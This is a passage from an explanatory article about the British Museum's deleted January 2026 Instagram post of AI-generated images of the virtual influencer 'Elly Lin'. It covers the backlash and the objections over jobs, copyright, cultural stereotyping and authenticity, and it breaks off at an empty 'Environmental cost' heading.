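# The British Museum's deleted AI-generated Instagram post of January 2026

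## Background: the museum, its social media and virtual influencers

On 27 January 2026 the British Museum in London shared AI-generated images on Instagram and Facebook that showed "Elly Lin" touring its galleries. Elly Lin is a virtual influencer, an invented person in whose name people or a company post computer-made images on social media. Archaeologists led a wave of hostile comments, and the museum took the images down about six hours later. It described them as user-generated content, which usually means pictures or videos that members of the public make and an institution shares on its own account.

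An Act of Parliament founded the museum in 1753. *The British Museum framework document* (2025), an agreement between the museum and the government's culture department (DCMS), describes it as a public body and a charity with a board of 25 trustees. The museum's duties are to hold a collection "representative of world cultures" and to see that the collection is safe, conserved, researched and exhibited. It had 6,440,120 visits in 2025, the second most of any attraction in the country, according to ArtDependence's *Natural History Museum is the most visited Attraction in the UK*.

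### A disputed collection

Several countries want parts of that collection back. The longest-running dispute is over the Parthenon Marbles, fifth-century BC sculptures that Lord Elgin, then Britain's ambassador to the Ottoman court, removed from the temple on the Acropolis in Athens. The museum has held them since 1817. Greece has long claimed them, but the museum's chair, George Osborne, says they "came here legitimately", as Harris reported in *British Museum's chair optimistic on possible alternating display of Parthenon Marbles* (2026).

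The main obstacle is ownership of the sculptures, more than their location. In a House of Lords exchange of July 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Parthenon Sculptures* (2025), the minister Baroness Twycross said that the trustees legally own them and that any loan agreement by definition acknowledges this. Greece refuses a loan for the same reason. Diplomats in Athens regard accepting one as an indirect admission that the museum is the owner, according to Euractiv's *Marbres du Parthénon* (2026), and five years of talks broke down over this in September 2026. The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, then pressed for the talks to resume, as Euronews reported in *'Shipwrecked': Greek PM wants urgent talks on Parthenon Marbles return* (2026). In October Osborne proposed that the sculptures alternate between London and Athens, which Greek officials called a "no-go".

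Nobody seriously disputes how the Benin Bronzes were taken. British forces captured Benin City, in what is now Nigeria, on 18 February 1897, destroyed homes and palaces, and looted the brass plaques, ivories and other works now known as the Benin Bronzes. Smarthistory describes the three-week campaign as an indiscriminate massacre. The British Museum holds about 900 objects from Benin, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Other museums have agreed to give up objects from their collections. The Horniman Museum and Gardens, also in London, announced in *Horniman to return ownership of Benin bronzes to Nigeria* that it would transfer ownership of 72 objects, and two museums in Zurich have sent pieces back, according to the South China Morning Post's *Switzerland returns famed Benin Bronzes to Nigeria* (2026).

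The British Museum has less freedom to follow them. Section 5 of the *British Museum Act 1963* lets the trustees part with an object only in narrow cases, chiefly when it is a duplicate, when it is printed matter from 1850 or later of which they keep a photographic copy, or when it is unfit to keep or ruined. They may lend objects, but only temporarily. The minister Chris Bryant (2025) wrote to a fellow MP that the government has no plans to change the law to allow a permanent move of the Parthenon sculptures. Benslama-Dabdoub (2026) argues in *Decolonising the Museum* that Britain should copy France, whose National Assembly voted unanimously in April 2026 to let the government return colonial-era objects without a separate act of parliament for each.

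### Visitors' pictures and why museums repost them

In January 2024, Simpson, Hale and Hanks found 671,000 Instagram posts with the hashtag #BritishMuseum, most of them from visitors and others acting independently of the museum (*Self-Representational Photography at the British Museum*, 2024). The museum has tolerated cameras since 1898, when its trustees complained in their minutes about "Kodak visitors". It now encourages photography with hashtags for particular exhibitions and signs reading "Share your photos".

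Simpson and her co-authors collected a week of such posts in 2022. They found 919, containing 4,768 pictures and videos, and studied a random sample of 70 posts. About a quarter of the photographs in the sample were selfies or portraits. Nearly two thirds of those showed the person in or beside the building, most often at the main entrance or in the Great Court, the covered courtyard at its centre. About a quarter showed the person with an object. The poses were conventional, with the visitor small against the architecture, often lined up with some feature of it, and other visitors out of the frame or far off. Simpson and her co-authors conclude that pictures which look spontaneous are carefully staged.

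Pictures that visitors post online are free material for a marketing department. In the American Alliance of Museums' *Attracting Visitors with User-Generated Content*, Amrita Gurney argues that a repost (publishing someone else's post on one's own account, usually with the maker tagged) works as word-of-mouth advertising. Gurney adds that reposts show a wider range of people than the older, white visitors of traditional museum publicity, so newcomers can see that the museum is for them. Gurney has an interest in this conclusion as head of marketing at CrowdRiff, which sells services for handling such pictures. The reasoning is plausible, but it depends on the person in the picture having actually come and enjoyed the visit.

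The usual checks before a repost do not test for that. They cover whether the maker has agreed, how to credit them, and whether the post exposes anyone's personal data. CrowdRiff's *Guide to UGC Marketing for Museums* has chapters on when a museum needs rights to a picture and how to get them. In Brighton, the Royal Pavilion & Museums Trust's *RPMT Social Media Policy 2020 2025* (2022) refers staff to the trust's separate policies on image reproduction and data protection. *Use images with confidence*, a sponsored 2026 article by the artists' rights body DACS, identifies permission, licensing and attribution as worries for busy museum teams. An AI-generated image can pass all of these checks, because somebody made it and that person can give permission and will usually be glad of the credit.

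Posts also get little scrutiny of other kinds. Museums post several times a day on several channels. The content strategist Louise Cohen told Dawson (2024), in *Social media backlash*, that it is "not realistic" to put every post through the same approval as a press release. Another consultant, Sierra LaDuke, recommended a review committee and said a group chat would be enough.

### The Roman army video of March 2024

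Dawson was writing about the British Museum, which had just apologised for a repost. In February 2024 the TikTok creator @hrhgeorgiana published a video filmed at the museum's exhibition *Legion: life in the Roman army*. In text over the footage, the creator advised single women ("Girlies") who wanted to meet a man to go to the exhibition "and walk around looking confused". The joke combined two that were already circulating. One came from the Swedish influencer Saskia Cort, who had told followers to ask the men in their lives how often they thought about the Roman Empire. In the other, women attracted men by looking helpless in hardware stores.

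On Sunday 3 March the museum reposted the video on TikTok and Instagram, adding a line about coming for the Romans and staying for the romance. Instagram users immediately called the post sexist. Artnet News reported in *The British Museum Attempts to Co-Opt the Roman Empire Meme, Fails* that some commenters said it belittled women who work as archaeologists. Alexandra Wilson, a professor at Oxford Brookes University, objected that a museum with such a broad audience could not assume people would understand a reference to TikTok. Another user understood the reference but still thought the post was "crap" because it stereotyped history as a male subject. The Roman archaeologist Claire Millington complained of the sexism and also of "fascist imagery", meaning the exhibition's big red banners, a motif that dictatorships later borrowed. Others defended the post, and one told Wilson that she had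 not understood the joke.

The museum first defended the posts in the comments, saying that "mansplaining is the butt of the joke" and that it was not really suggesting women should pretend to be stupid. LaDuke told Dawson that she would have advised against arguing back, which seldom changes anyone's mind and can look like picking a fight. The museum then deleted the posts, while the creator's original stayed up. In a statement to The Independent that began "We reposted a viral video from a female influencer", the museum called the video a playful joke and apologised to anyone it had offended.

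That opening puts the video's origin before the apology. The origin did matter to some degree, because a young woman's joke about men who explain things reads differently on her own account than on a national museum's. But the distinction was easily lost. Dawson and Artnet News both describe the "Girlies" text as part of the video that the museum reposted, whereas The Independent, a national newspaper, was within days presenting it as a caption the museum wrote.

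The Roman army video is the closest precedent for the January 2026 post, because in both cases the material came from outside the museum. But everything people disliked in the video was readable on the screen, so a colleague in LaDuke's group chat could have spotted it. A hurried member of staff may not notice that a realistic picture of a woman in a gallery is AI-generated unless it carries an AI label, a notice that its content was made or altered with AI.

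### Virtual influencers and how their pictures are made

Virtual influencers existed before the software that now produces many of them. In *Virtual influencers*, Audrezet, Koles and colleagues define them as digital personas, made with computer-generated imagery, AI or both, whose curated storylines and personalities make them fictional characters who behave like social media influencers. Some are cartoons or animals, such as Guggimon, a rabbit with 1.3 million Instagram followers. The best known is Lil Miquela, who looks like a young woman, is open about being artificial and had more than 7.6 million followers across six platforms in April 2025.

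Characters of that generation take skilled labour to make. Artists build a figure as a three-dimensional computer model, dress and pose it, light it to match a photographed background, and blend the two. They have to repeat much of this for every new picture. A generative image model, which is software trained on very many existing images to produce new ones from text or example images, removes most of this work. Audrezet and colleagues note that such tools can show a character in new poses, outfits or settings with less manual rendering.

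Most of these models work by diffusion. In training, the software adds a measured amount of random noise, like the static on an old television, to a captioned picture. A neural network then estimates the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The software compares the estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over millions or billions of pictures, at every noise level from a light grain to pure static.

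To make a new picture, the software starts with static and a typed description. The network uses the description to estimate which part of the static is noise, and the software subtracts some of that noise, typically repeating the process a few dozen times. Broad shapes appear first, and details such as skin, cloth and lettering appear later. Many systems make each estimate twice, with and without the description, and exaggerate the difference to make the picture match the description more closely. Some newer generators, including the one OpenAI built into ChatGPT in March 2025, instead build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

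Either method produces a picture that looks plausible but does not record anything. A request for a woman beside an Egyptian relief, for example, may produce rows of signs that resemble hieroglyphs but do not spell anything.

Each picture begins from fresh static, so the same description produces a different woman every time, but an influencer account needs a face that followers recognise. Operators can solve this by fine-tuning the model. They generate a face they like, collect perhaps twenty good pictures of it, and train the model a little further on those pictures, paired with an invented name. Using the name in a description then produces that face. Many recent models do not need fine-tuning because they accept pictures as well as text. The operator uploads a portrait and asks for the same woman on a staircase in a different coat. Small features still vary between pictures, and the operator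 discards the failures.

A real gallery can enter the picture in much the same ways. A famous room may appear in the training pictures often enough for the model to produce a fair likeness from its name alone. For a more exact result, the operator can start with a photograph of the room, mark out an area and have the model add the figure only there, leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. The operator can also give the model both the photograph and the portrait and have it redraw the whole scene, but the sculptures and labels behind the figure may then be subtly wrong. Nobody has to visit the museum, because visitors have posted thousands of photographs of its rooms, which also show a standard way of posing in them.

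*The influencers with millions of followers who don't actually exist* (Durante, 2026) treats virtual influencers as corporate property. That description fits the famous ones. Staff at an agency called Brud wrote and managed Lil Miquela, and the Chinese start-up Xmov created Ling, who has promoted Tesla, *Vogue* and a tea brand. The description fits less well now that one person with a subscription can do work that once required a studio. Audrezet and colleagues include individual creators among those who run such accounts.

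The money comes mainly from brands, which pay for the character to appear with their products. Lil Miquela, for example, has worked with Calvin Klein, Samsung and BMW. Influencer marketing as a whole, most of it with human influencers, was worth an estimated 33 billion US dollars in 2025. A virtual influencer gives the brand control, since the character never has an off day or says anything unscripted. But in experiments by Song and colleagues, which Audrezet and colleagues summarise, people judged brands less authentic when a virtual influencer endorsed them than when a human did. The effect weakened if the character had visible flaws and reversed if it promoted several brands.

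An operator whose account has few followers has little to sell, and needs to attract attention before earning income. A repost by a national museum brings that attention for free and puts the museum's name next to the character's.

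## October 2025 to 27 January 2026: the images, the repost and the removal

The pictures of Elly Lin in the British Museum first appeared on the character's Instagram account in October 2025, about three months before the museum shared them, according to PetaPixel's *British Museum Deletes AI-Generated Pictures After Backlash* (2026). The account, @ellylin1101, has a display line that includes the words "Fashion enthusiast" and "Cozy Lifestyle", as shown in Creative Bloq's *I can't ignore the irony of the British Museum's AI scandal*. The line doesn't indicate that the woman is artificial, although there may have been a notice elsewhere on the profile.

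The October caption defended the museum's right to its collection. Writing as Lin, its author began "I know some might question why I admire the British Museum" and acknowledged the museum's "controversial history". The author then argued that the museum's objects, "though far from home, have been preserved and protected", and that many would not have survived the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's political campaign of 1966 to 1976, in which Red Guards smashed temples and antiquities across China.

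Defenders of Western museums have often argued that removing objects saved them. Lin's caption bases this argument on the Cultural Revolution, so it covers very little of the British Museum's collection and does not apply to the Parthenon Marbles, the Benin Bronzes or anything from Mexico. Even for Chinese objects, the argument is a reason to be glad that they were in London in 1966, but it does not settle whether they should still be there sixty years later.

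The caption is also more persuasive because readers would naturally take it as the view of a young woman with a Chinese surname who had visited the galleries, considered the criticism and sided with the museum. She does not exist, and it is not known who wrote the caption, or had a language model write it, or why.

### The museum's post

On Tuesday 27 January 2026, the museum posted four images of Lin on Instagram and Facebook. It replaced the October caption with its own: "Taking time to take a closer look is always worthwhile." *British Museum's A.I.-Generated Post Sparks Online Backlash* (Lawson-Tancred, 2026) quotes this caption. Artnet published the report on 2 February, and most later accounts draw on it.

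The museum added the hashtag #YourMuseum. According to *The British Museum's New Controversial Chapter*, an article in Aberdeen University's student newspaper, The Gaudie, the museum uses this hashtag for user-generated content, but this became known only later. Followers who did not know this had little reason to think that the four polished pictures came from outside the museum, since they appeared on its account with a caption written in its voice.

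The museum also tagged two accounts, Lin's and that of V8 Global, which Lawson-Tancred describes as an AI marketing agency. Anyone who tapped Lin's tag and scrolled back to October would have found the passage about the Cultural Revolution. The museum had in effect linked its followers to a defence of its own collecting, though its staff may not have read the passage.

### The pictures

All the images show the same young woman looking at an exhibit, usually in profile. PetaPixel ran five pictures with its article, one more than the museum posted, and did not say which four the museum had used.

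In one of the five, she wears a red embroidered gown and studies ornate plates and paintings. In another, she wears a purple outfit in front of a large stone sculpture. In a third, she wears green traditional dress and looks at brightly coloured ceramic reliefs on the wall of a gallery with a wooden floor and glass cases. In a fourth, she is beside a carved stone relief on a red wall, in a colourful sweater and a black skirt. In the last, she wears a blue dress and white heels and reads documents in a display case, with shelves of books behind her.

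Cultureel Persbureau's *The British Museum's AI illusion* (2026), from a Dutch arts news site, describes two of the images differently. In one, the woman wears East Asian clothing, and in the other she wears "Mexican-looking motifs" while looking at an Aztec object. The second is probably the sweater picture, but PetaPixel does not identify the carving, and the museum has Maya reliefs from Mexico as well as Aztec objects. The mixture of costumes became one of the critics' main complaints.

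Viewers also found faults in the images of a kind common in generated pictures. PetaPixel pointed out that the woman in the sweater appears to be looking at the wall, not the carving. If that picture was among the museum's four, it was a poor match for the caption about taking a closer look. Steph Black, an archaeologist and PhD student at Durham University, complained of "weird lighting" and a neck "tilted back at an odd unnatural angle".

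None of the faults proves much alone. Gallery lighting is often strange, and people posing for a camera often look past the object they are meant to be admiring. The changes of clothing were a better clue for anyone who thought the pictures came from a visitor, since most people wear one outfit to a museum. But a fashion influencer might bring several outfits or come on several days, so the changes were only a reason to check the account.

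### Six hours online

Creative Bloq reported that followers soon noticed the two accounts the museum had tagged, one belonging to an AI model and the other to an AI agency. The tags, placed where the museum would normally credit a photographer, were better evidence that the pictures were AI-generated than details such as necks and lighting.

The reaction was immediate, according to The Gaudie, and some commenters demanded an apology. PetaPixel, citing Artnet, reports a "barrage of really negative comments". None of these reports gives the number of comments. Several archaeologists also criticised the museum on their own social media accounts. PetaPixel credits Black, who has 200,000 Instagram followers, with drawing attention to the post.

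The museum took the post down the same day, after about six hours according to The Gaudie and six according to Cultureel Persbureau. These estimates may not be independent, because *Haute Slop*, Hromack's later essay on AI in art and fashion, attributes the figure to Artnet's report. None of these sources gives the time of the posting or the deletion. "About six hours" is the best figure available, and PetaPixel's "just a few hours" is consistent with it.

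People then complained under the museum's other posts. One post showed a real person looking at a feather cloak that King Kamehameha I of Hawaii had given to George III. Black made her remarks about lighting and necks in a comment under this post, sarcastically praising the picture as a "lovely non AI image taken by a real human photographer". When PetaPixel published its article on 4 February, her comment had 266 likes and the museum's page was still getting large numbers of comments about the deleted images.

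The removal also drew criticism. One critic quoted by Creative Bloq wrote of the museum that "clearly they didn't have the nerve to back it up". Black said that the museum had since unfollowed her on Instagram, which she perceived as a "threat", a strong word for an unfollow. PetaPixel reports no response from the museum about this.

The museum's removal of its post did not affect Lin's account. Creative Bloq could still embed one of Lin's posts in an article of 7 February.

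### V8 Global

The company that the museum tagged is very probably V8 Global, which has its head office in London and operations in Hong Kong. Its name and trade both match. The company's pages about itself and its services do not mention Elly Lin or the British Museum, but this is weak evidence either way, because its home page shows an event held in April 2026 and so was at least partly updated after the row.

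The company describes itself as an AI consultancy and "not a marketing agency". It says it builds and runs AI systems that handle sales and marketing for small and medium-sized businesses, including customer outreach and content writing. By its own timeline, it began in Hong Kong in 2016, had 700 clients at its peak in 2021, rebuilt its business around AI in 2023 and incorporated in the United Kingdom in 2026. V8 Global's home page, *AI-Powered Business Intelligence*, claims more than 15 years in business, which does not fit a 2016 founding.

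In practice, there is little difference between a consultancy and a marketing agency. The company's main product, Axia, is labelled an "AI Marketing Operating System" on the home page, and another page is titled *AI Marketing for UK SMEs*. The home page also features Idy Barnes, a bilingual property agent for whom V8 Global made AI videos. Barnes says her earlier videos got fewer than a hundred views each, and the AI ones got over a thousand. A company that does this work could easily produce pictures of an invented woman in a museum. A character with a Chinese surname who talks about the Cultural Revolution would also suit a business whose clients are mostly in Hong Kong and Britain.

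All of this evidence is circumstantial. V8 Global might own the character, run the account for a client, or have supplied only the software or the pictures. Hromack states that V8 Global produced the images but gives no source. The tag shows only that whoever prepared the museum's post connected the company with the pictures in some way.

V8 Global says that software can carry out routine work but that people should decide "what we say publicly" and "who we approach". If the company does run the account, then by its own principles a person should have approved the October caption's lines about the Cultural Revolution. If anyone offered the pictures to the museum, a person should have made that decision too.

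### What is not documented

The dates, the museum's caption, the hashtag, the tags and the removal are well documented, and the museum has acknowledged posting AI content made by someone else. Much less is known about how the post came about.

It is unclear whether the museum's post had an AI label. PetaPixel, Creative Bloq, The Gaudie and Cultureel Persbureau do not mention one, and the museum's caption did not disclose that the images were AI-generated. Followers who worked this out from the tags presumably saw no label. Lin's October post could have had one even if the museum's did not.

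The museum told Artnet that it does not post AI-created images and that it removed these "recognizing the potential sensitivity". Its statement does not make clear whether staff knew the images were AI-generated when they posted them. They may have learned this from the comments, or they may have known from the start and thought that the rule covered only images the museum made itself.

The tags suggest that staff could have known the images were AI-generated. Somebody at the museum had to enter both account names, and looking at either account might have been enough to tell. But people who credit pictures in a hurry often copy the names from the original post without opening the accounts. The simplest explanation is that someone assumed the images were a visitor's, copied the credits and did not check further. This fits the evidence and the loose checks that museums usually apply to social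 media, but nobody has confirmed it.

It is not known how the museum found the pictures, which were already about three months old. Lin's operator may have used the museum's hashtag, or somebody may have sent the images in. If staff asked for permission, as is usual, they were in contact with the operator before 27 January, and that exchange would probably show what they knew. No report mentions one. The reports also do not identify who chose the pictures or who approved them, and one person may have done both.

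Some writers have assumed that the museum commissioned the images. Creative Bloq calls the post a "promo", and Hromack asks why the museum "allowed an agency to generate what could have been simply photographed". Neither cites a contract, a payment or a statement from anyone involved. The pictures had already appeared on Lin's account in October, which counts against a commission, and a museum paying for publicity would hardly have approved a caption that began with its "controversial history". The museum also described the images as user-generated content, which suggests that it didn't commission them, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

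An unpaid arrangement is harder to rule out. V8 Global could have offered the pictures free in exchange for the tag, which would have been good publicity for a company selling AI marketing. The museum's description of the images as user-generated would then have been true, but the "user" would have been a business advertising its services.

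## The objections, tested one by one

Some of the complaints about the Elly Lin pictures apply to any AI-generated image, while others are specific to the British Museum or to the woman's clothes.

### Jobs

Steph Black, the archaeologist who drew attention to the post, thought the museum was "testing the waters" to see whether the public would accept AI images. She told Artnet that if the public did, the museum could "fire or not hire creatives and professionals". The Gaudie took this to mean that the museum wanted to cut costs by replacing staff.

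Nobody has produced evidence of such a plan, and none of the reports mentions a redundancy, a cancelled commission or a contract for AI pictures. The museum's behaviour also doesn't fit the theory well. If it were trying out AI pictures, it would presumably have used ones it had made or bought, and left them up long enough to learn something. Instead it shared pictures that had been on someone else's account for three months, and deleted them within hours. Black could reply that the museum could still learn from six hours of angry comments, and that no employer announces job cuts in advance. Both points are fair, but they show only that the theory is possible.

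The repost probably didn't deprive any professional of a fee either. In a post tagged #YourMuseum, Elly Lin most likely took the place of a real visitor. One critic quoted by Creative Bloq made this complaint, citing the "many visitor photos they could have reposted". Any lost work resulted from the operator's earlier use of AI. A fashion account fronted by a human needs a model and clothes, and often a photographer and a stylist, but Elly Lin's operator could do without all of them.

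Black's broader worry, that institutions will pay fewer people for pictures once AI ones become acceptable, is better supported. The Association of Photographers, a British professional body, published a survey of its members on 27 January 2026. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 58% of respondents said they had lost work to generative AI, and that the number of commissioned images members licensed had fallen by 65%.

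These figures are less reliable than they look. About 600 of the association's 3,000 members replied, and photographers who have lost work have more reason to fill in such a survey. The respondents also reported a 10% rise in income in a year. PetaPixel gives the average loss as £34,900 a person and the total as roughly £1 million. Dividing the total by the average gives about 29 people, which suggests that very few of the 600 gave a figure for their losses.

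Studies of what artists do give firmer support than studies of what they report. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examined posts on Pixiv, a platform for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, before and after the launch of a prominent image generator. It focused on artists already on the site who did not adopt AI as a main tool, which was most of them. Illustrators posted significantly fewer pictures after the launch, and their work attracted fewer bookmarks. Those who drew characters that AI users also favoured, from franchises such as Pokémon, cut back the most.

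Comic artists on the same site were less affected. Kim and colleagues attribute this to comics needing closely matched pictures, which the generator was bad at producing. That protection may not last, since the operator of a virtual influencer can already keep the same face across a whole series of pictures.

Freelance hiring, which Pixiv uploads don't measure, has moved the same way. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises results from Demirci and colleagues (2025), who found that generative AI cut online job postings for image creation by 17%. It also cites Hui and colleagues (2024), who found that even high-quality freelancers lost work and earnings to image models.

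Evidence on the other side mostly concerns a wider group of workers. Christos Makridis, in the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, compared artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to AI and found no clear early fall in pay in the more exposed ones. But Makridis ranked occupations by their exposure to language models, so the result is weak evidence about illustrators competing with image generators. The employment findings were unstable, and employment would probably change before pay. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose over six months, and describes the change as work being redistributed, not replaced. But Adobe sells AI image tools, and six months is a short time.

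So Black was probably right about the market for freelance illustration. Her claim about what the museum intended remains a guess.

### Consent

PetaPixel attributed the hostility to AI images partly to the fact that developers built the generators from the work of millions of photographers and artists "without permission or compensation". This is accurate as a general description. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that developers frequently train models on billions of copyright works, often in the countries with the most permissive laws. But Adobe and the picture agency Getty Images both sell generators that they say they trained on licensed pictures. Nobody has reported which model produced Elly Lin.

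It is harder to say whether any of this broke British law. Anyone who copies protected works in the UK to train a commercial model generally needs permission, because the exception for computer analysis of texts and data covers only non-commercial research. That rule largely doesn't apply to developers who do the copying abroad, which is why the leading British case failed.

Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, and it dropped its claims about training. British law also forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" of a work, and Getty still argued that the model itself was one, because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

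The High Court rejected this on 4 November 2025. A trained network holds numbers that were adjusted using the training pictures, and Getty did not claim that it stored the pictures themselves. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that a key question on appeal is whether a model must contain a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. Getty did win a narrow trade mark claim over its watermarks.

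In December the judge, Joanna Smith, gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point, which she called "both novel and important". In her ruling, the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she wanted the order to record that Getty had fought the abandoned claims as far as closing submissions and then dropped them, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. Getty was due to take its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Even if Getty wins, no British court will have ruled on whether training an image model on other people's pictures is lawful.

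Ministers have not settled the matter either. Between December 2024 and February 2025 the government consulted on four options: leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, let developers use anything, or let them use anything whose owner had not opted out. It preferred the last. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reports that only 3% of respondents agreed. Creators thought opting out would be impractical, while some people in the AI industry thought the plan was stricter than the rules abroad.

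In March 2026 the UK government dropped its preference and said it would not change copyright law until it was confident the changes would work. It promised to develop best practice on disclosing training data, which falls well short of a duty to disclose. Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for such a duty. In August the government responded by referring to the review it had announced in March. On 13 October the chair of the Commons culture committee, Caroline Dinenage, was still asking which minister was responsible for the subject. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she noted that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take.

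The British Museum trained no model and, as far as anyone knows, bought nothing from a company that did. That is a reasonable defence against a charge of infringement, but a weaker one against the complaint that the museum lent its name to the practice. Museum staff normally ask the maker's permission before a repost, because they accept that people should have a say in how others use their pictures. With an AI image, they ask the person who generated it but not the people whose pictures trained the model, who may include visitors who photographed the same galleries.

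Using only licensed generators would meet part of this objection but would not satisfy everyone. In the photographers' survey, 98.4% wanted compensation for past use of their work, but 89.9% said they had no interest in licensing their pictures for training.

### Culture

Black also objected that the post showed East Asian and Mexican traditional dress and artefacts "as if all these cultures are the same". Natalie Fear, in Creative Bloq, called the effect "cultural dress-up" and blamed "Western-biased AI". The Gaudie offered the same explanation more tentatively.

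Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) measured that bias in *CulturalFrames*. They wrote 983 descriptions of scenes from ten countries, covering topics such as family life, greetings and religion. Four leading image models produced 3,637 pictures from these descriptions, and the researchers collected more than 10,000 detailed human judgements of them. On average, the pictures failed to meet cultural expectations 44% of the time. In 68% of those failures, the picture lacked something the description had explicitly requested. In 49%, it got wrong something that the description left unsaid but that people familiar with the culture would expect. Some pictures failed in both ways.

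An older study, *ViSAGe* (Jha et al., 2024), addresses the complaint about costume more directly. It generated pictures of people of 135 nationalities and checked them for visible stereotypes, such as the sombrero. Stereotypical attributes were three times as likely as other attributes to appear in pictures of the nationality concerned. The study used an early version of Stable Diffusion. Newer generators follow instructions much better, but *CulturalFrames* suggests that they still have this problem.

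An image model with these tendencies could easily add a vaguely Mexican pattern when asked for a woman beside an Aztec carving. But each picture comes from a separate request, so the model would not have planned a series in which one woman changes her clothes to suit the exhibits. That plan must have come from whoever wrote the requests, or from a language model that this person used and did not overrule. The same person chose which pictures to keep, and someone at the museum then picked four of them. The image model may explain the details of the clothes, but the operator is responsible for the idea of dressing the woman to match the exhibits. A more accurate model would have made the clothes more accurate without changing that idea.

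Nobody has shown that the details were wrong, and none of the published accounts names a garment or the community that wears it. The critics may well be right that the clothes are generic, but a textile expert would have to examine them to confirm it.

Few people would object, either, to a real visitor wearing dress of this kind if she had a connection to it. The museum would probably be pleased if a woman of Chinese descent wore an embroidered gown to see Chinese porcelain. If a human influencer then changed into Mexican dress for the Aztec objects, she would attract much the same criticism as Elly Lin did, so this part of the complaint is not really about AI. But Elly Lin's clothes were never made or bought, whereas a human influencer could tell a follower where she had bought the blouse and who had woven it. A museum records the same kind of facts about the textiles it owns.

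The Denver Art Museum faced a harder version of the problem while preparing a label for a Tibetan collar. Westword, a Denver paper, reports that staff wanted to show visitors how people wore it but could not find a genuine Tibetan photograph that they were free to use. Many of the available pictures showed similar collars on people from China or elsewhere in Asia, and staff were "cautious not to misrepresent Tibetan culture", so they explored using an AI-generated illustration. They took much more care over their sources than anyone seems to have taken with Elly Lin. But an image model learns from existing pictures. If photographs of Tibetans wearing the collar are scarce, the model was probably trained on few of them, and its illustration is likely to contain the kind of mistake that staff were trying to avoid.

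### Authenticity

Guido van Nispen, a Dutch media executive, made the fullest case in Cultureel Persbureau that the pictures damaged the museum itself. Van Nispen reported critics' view that AI images blur the line between documentation and fiction, and argued that museums draw their authority from keeping real objects and explaining them reliably. A museum loses some of that authority if it publishes a convincing picture of something that never happened and doesn't say so.

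Archaeologists were wary of invented pictures long before AI. A scholar who makes digital reconstructions writes in Sapiens that the field already treated images of the past with "extreme caution". Reconstructions always involve guesswork, and some artists hide it. According to ZME Science, the illustrator Simon James noted that they put clouds of smoke over the parts nobody knows how to draw. The usual remedy is to keep the guesses and tell viewers which parts rest on evidence.

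By that standard, an invented visitor matters much less than an invented object. If the museum exhibited a fake Aztec carving, scholars might cite it, and visitors would leave with false beliefs about the Aztecs. Nobody learns anything false about a carving from a picture of a woman who was never in the room with it. Museums have also long used hired models in their advertising, and nobody assumes that the family on a poster are ordinary visitors.

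The comparison with posters is limited because the museum did not present Elly Lin as advertising. It posted her under a hashtag for the public's own pictures, which are persuasive because the people in them chose to come. An invented visitor among them resembles a fake review. The harm is modest, since admission to the permanent collection is free and nobody lost money by believing she was real. Still, it is a kind of deception, and the museum presumably would not want it done on its behalf, even by accident.

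The objection would be more serious if a model redrew the whole scenes, because the museum would then have published false pictures of its own collection, under a caption recommending a closer look. This possibility has had little attention. If the operator only added the figure to real photographs, the objection applies only to that figure. Anyone with access to the galleries could check in an afternoon by comparing them with the pictures, but no published account reports that anyone has tried.

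The artist Elias Marrow had tested the more serious case a few months earlier by hanging an AI-generated picture and its own label on the wall of a Welsh museum. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Artist Sneaks Framed A.I. Portrait and Accompanying Label Onto a Museum's Gallery*, a visitor alerted the staff, wondering why "such a poor-quality A.I. piece" was there with nothing to identify it as AI. People expect curators to have checked everything on a gallery wall, so hanging there gave Marrow's picture authority. Followers probably expect less checking of an Instagram account, even when it carries the museum's name.

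### Irony

The joke about the post circulated in two forms. PetaPixel saw "a certain irony" in AI-generated pictures being shared by a museum accused of holding stolen art, treating the two offences as alike. An X user quoted by Creative Bloq considered AI trivial compared with the collection, and was amused that anyone would single it out as the "ethically questionable" thing about the British Museum.

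Photographers' groups already used the language of looting. That same week the Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) accused the AI industry of "industrial-scale theft of the UK's cultural riches", a phrase that campaigners for the Benin Bronzes could use almost unchanged. In the disputes over both museum objects and AI, the stronger party took first and argued about permission afterwards. Each now relies on law that suits it, the museum's trustees on British law and the developers on the laws of more permissive countries. Both also argue that they serve the public, since millions of people see the objects and millions use the software.

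Calling both AI training and the looting of Benin City theft hides the difference between copying something and taking it by force. A photographer whose work ends up in a training set may lose income and control over that work, which is a real injury, but still has the photograph. The people of Benin City lost the plaques themselves, along with their homes and many lives, to an invading army.

The possible remedies also differ, and those for AI are weaker. A museum can return a bronze if the law allows, but a developer has no reliable way to remove one photographer's contribution from a finished model without retraining it. The practical remedies are therefore to pay for past use and get permission for future use.

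Both accusations are also too broad. The museum did not take everything it holds by force or fraud. The Hawaiian feather cloak, for instance, was a royal gift. Likewise, some companies that make image models say they paid for their training pictures.

The irony does not show that anyone did wrong, and the museum's critics could be right about the marbles and wrong about AI, or the reverse. But it explains why the museum was a poor place to argue that permission is a technicality, because its curators spend much of their time answering questions about who agreed to what. Elly Lin's original caption, which defended keeping objects far from home, had linked the two subjects before any critic did.

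### Environmental cost

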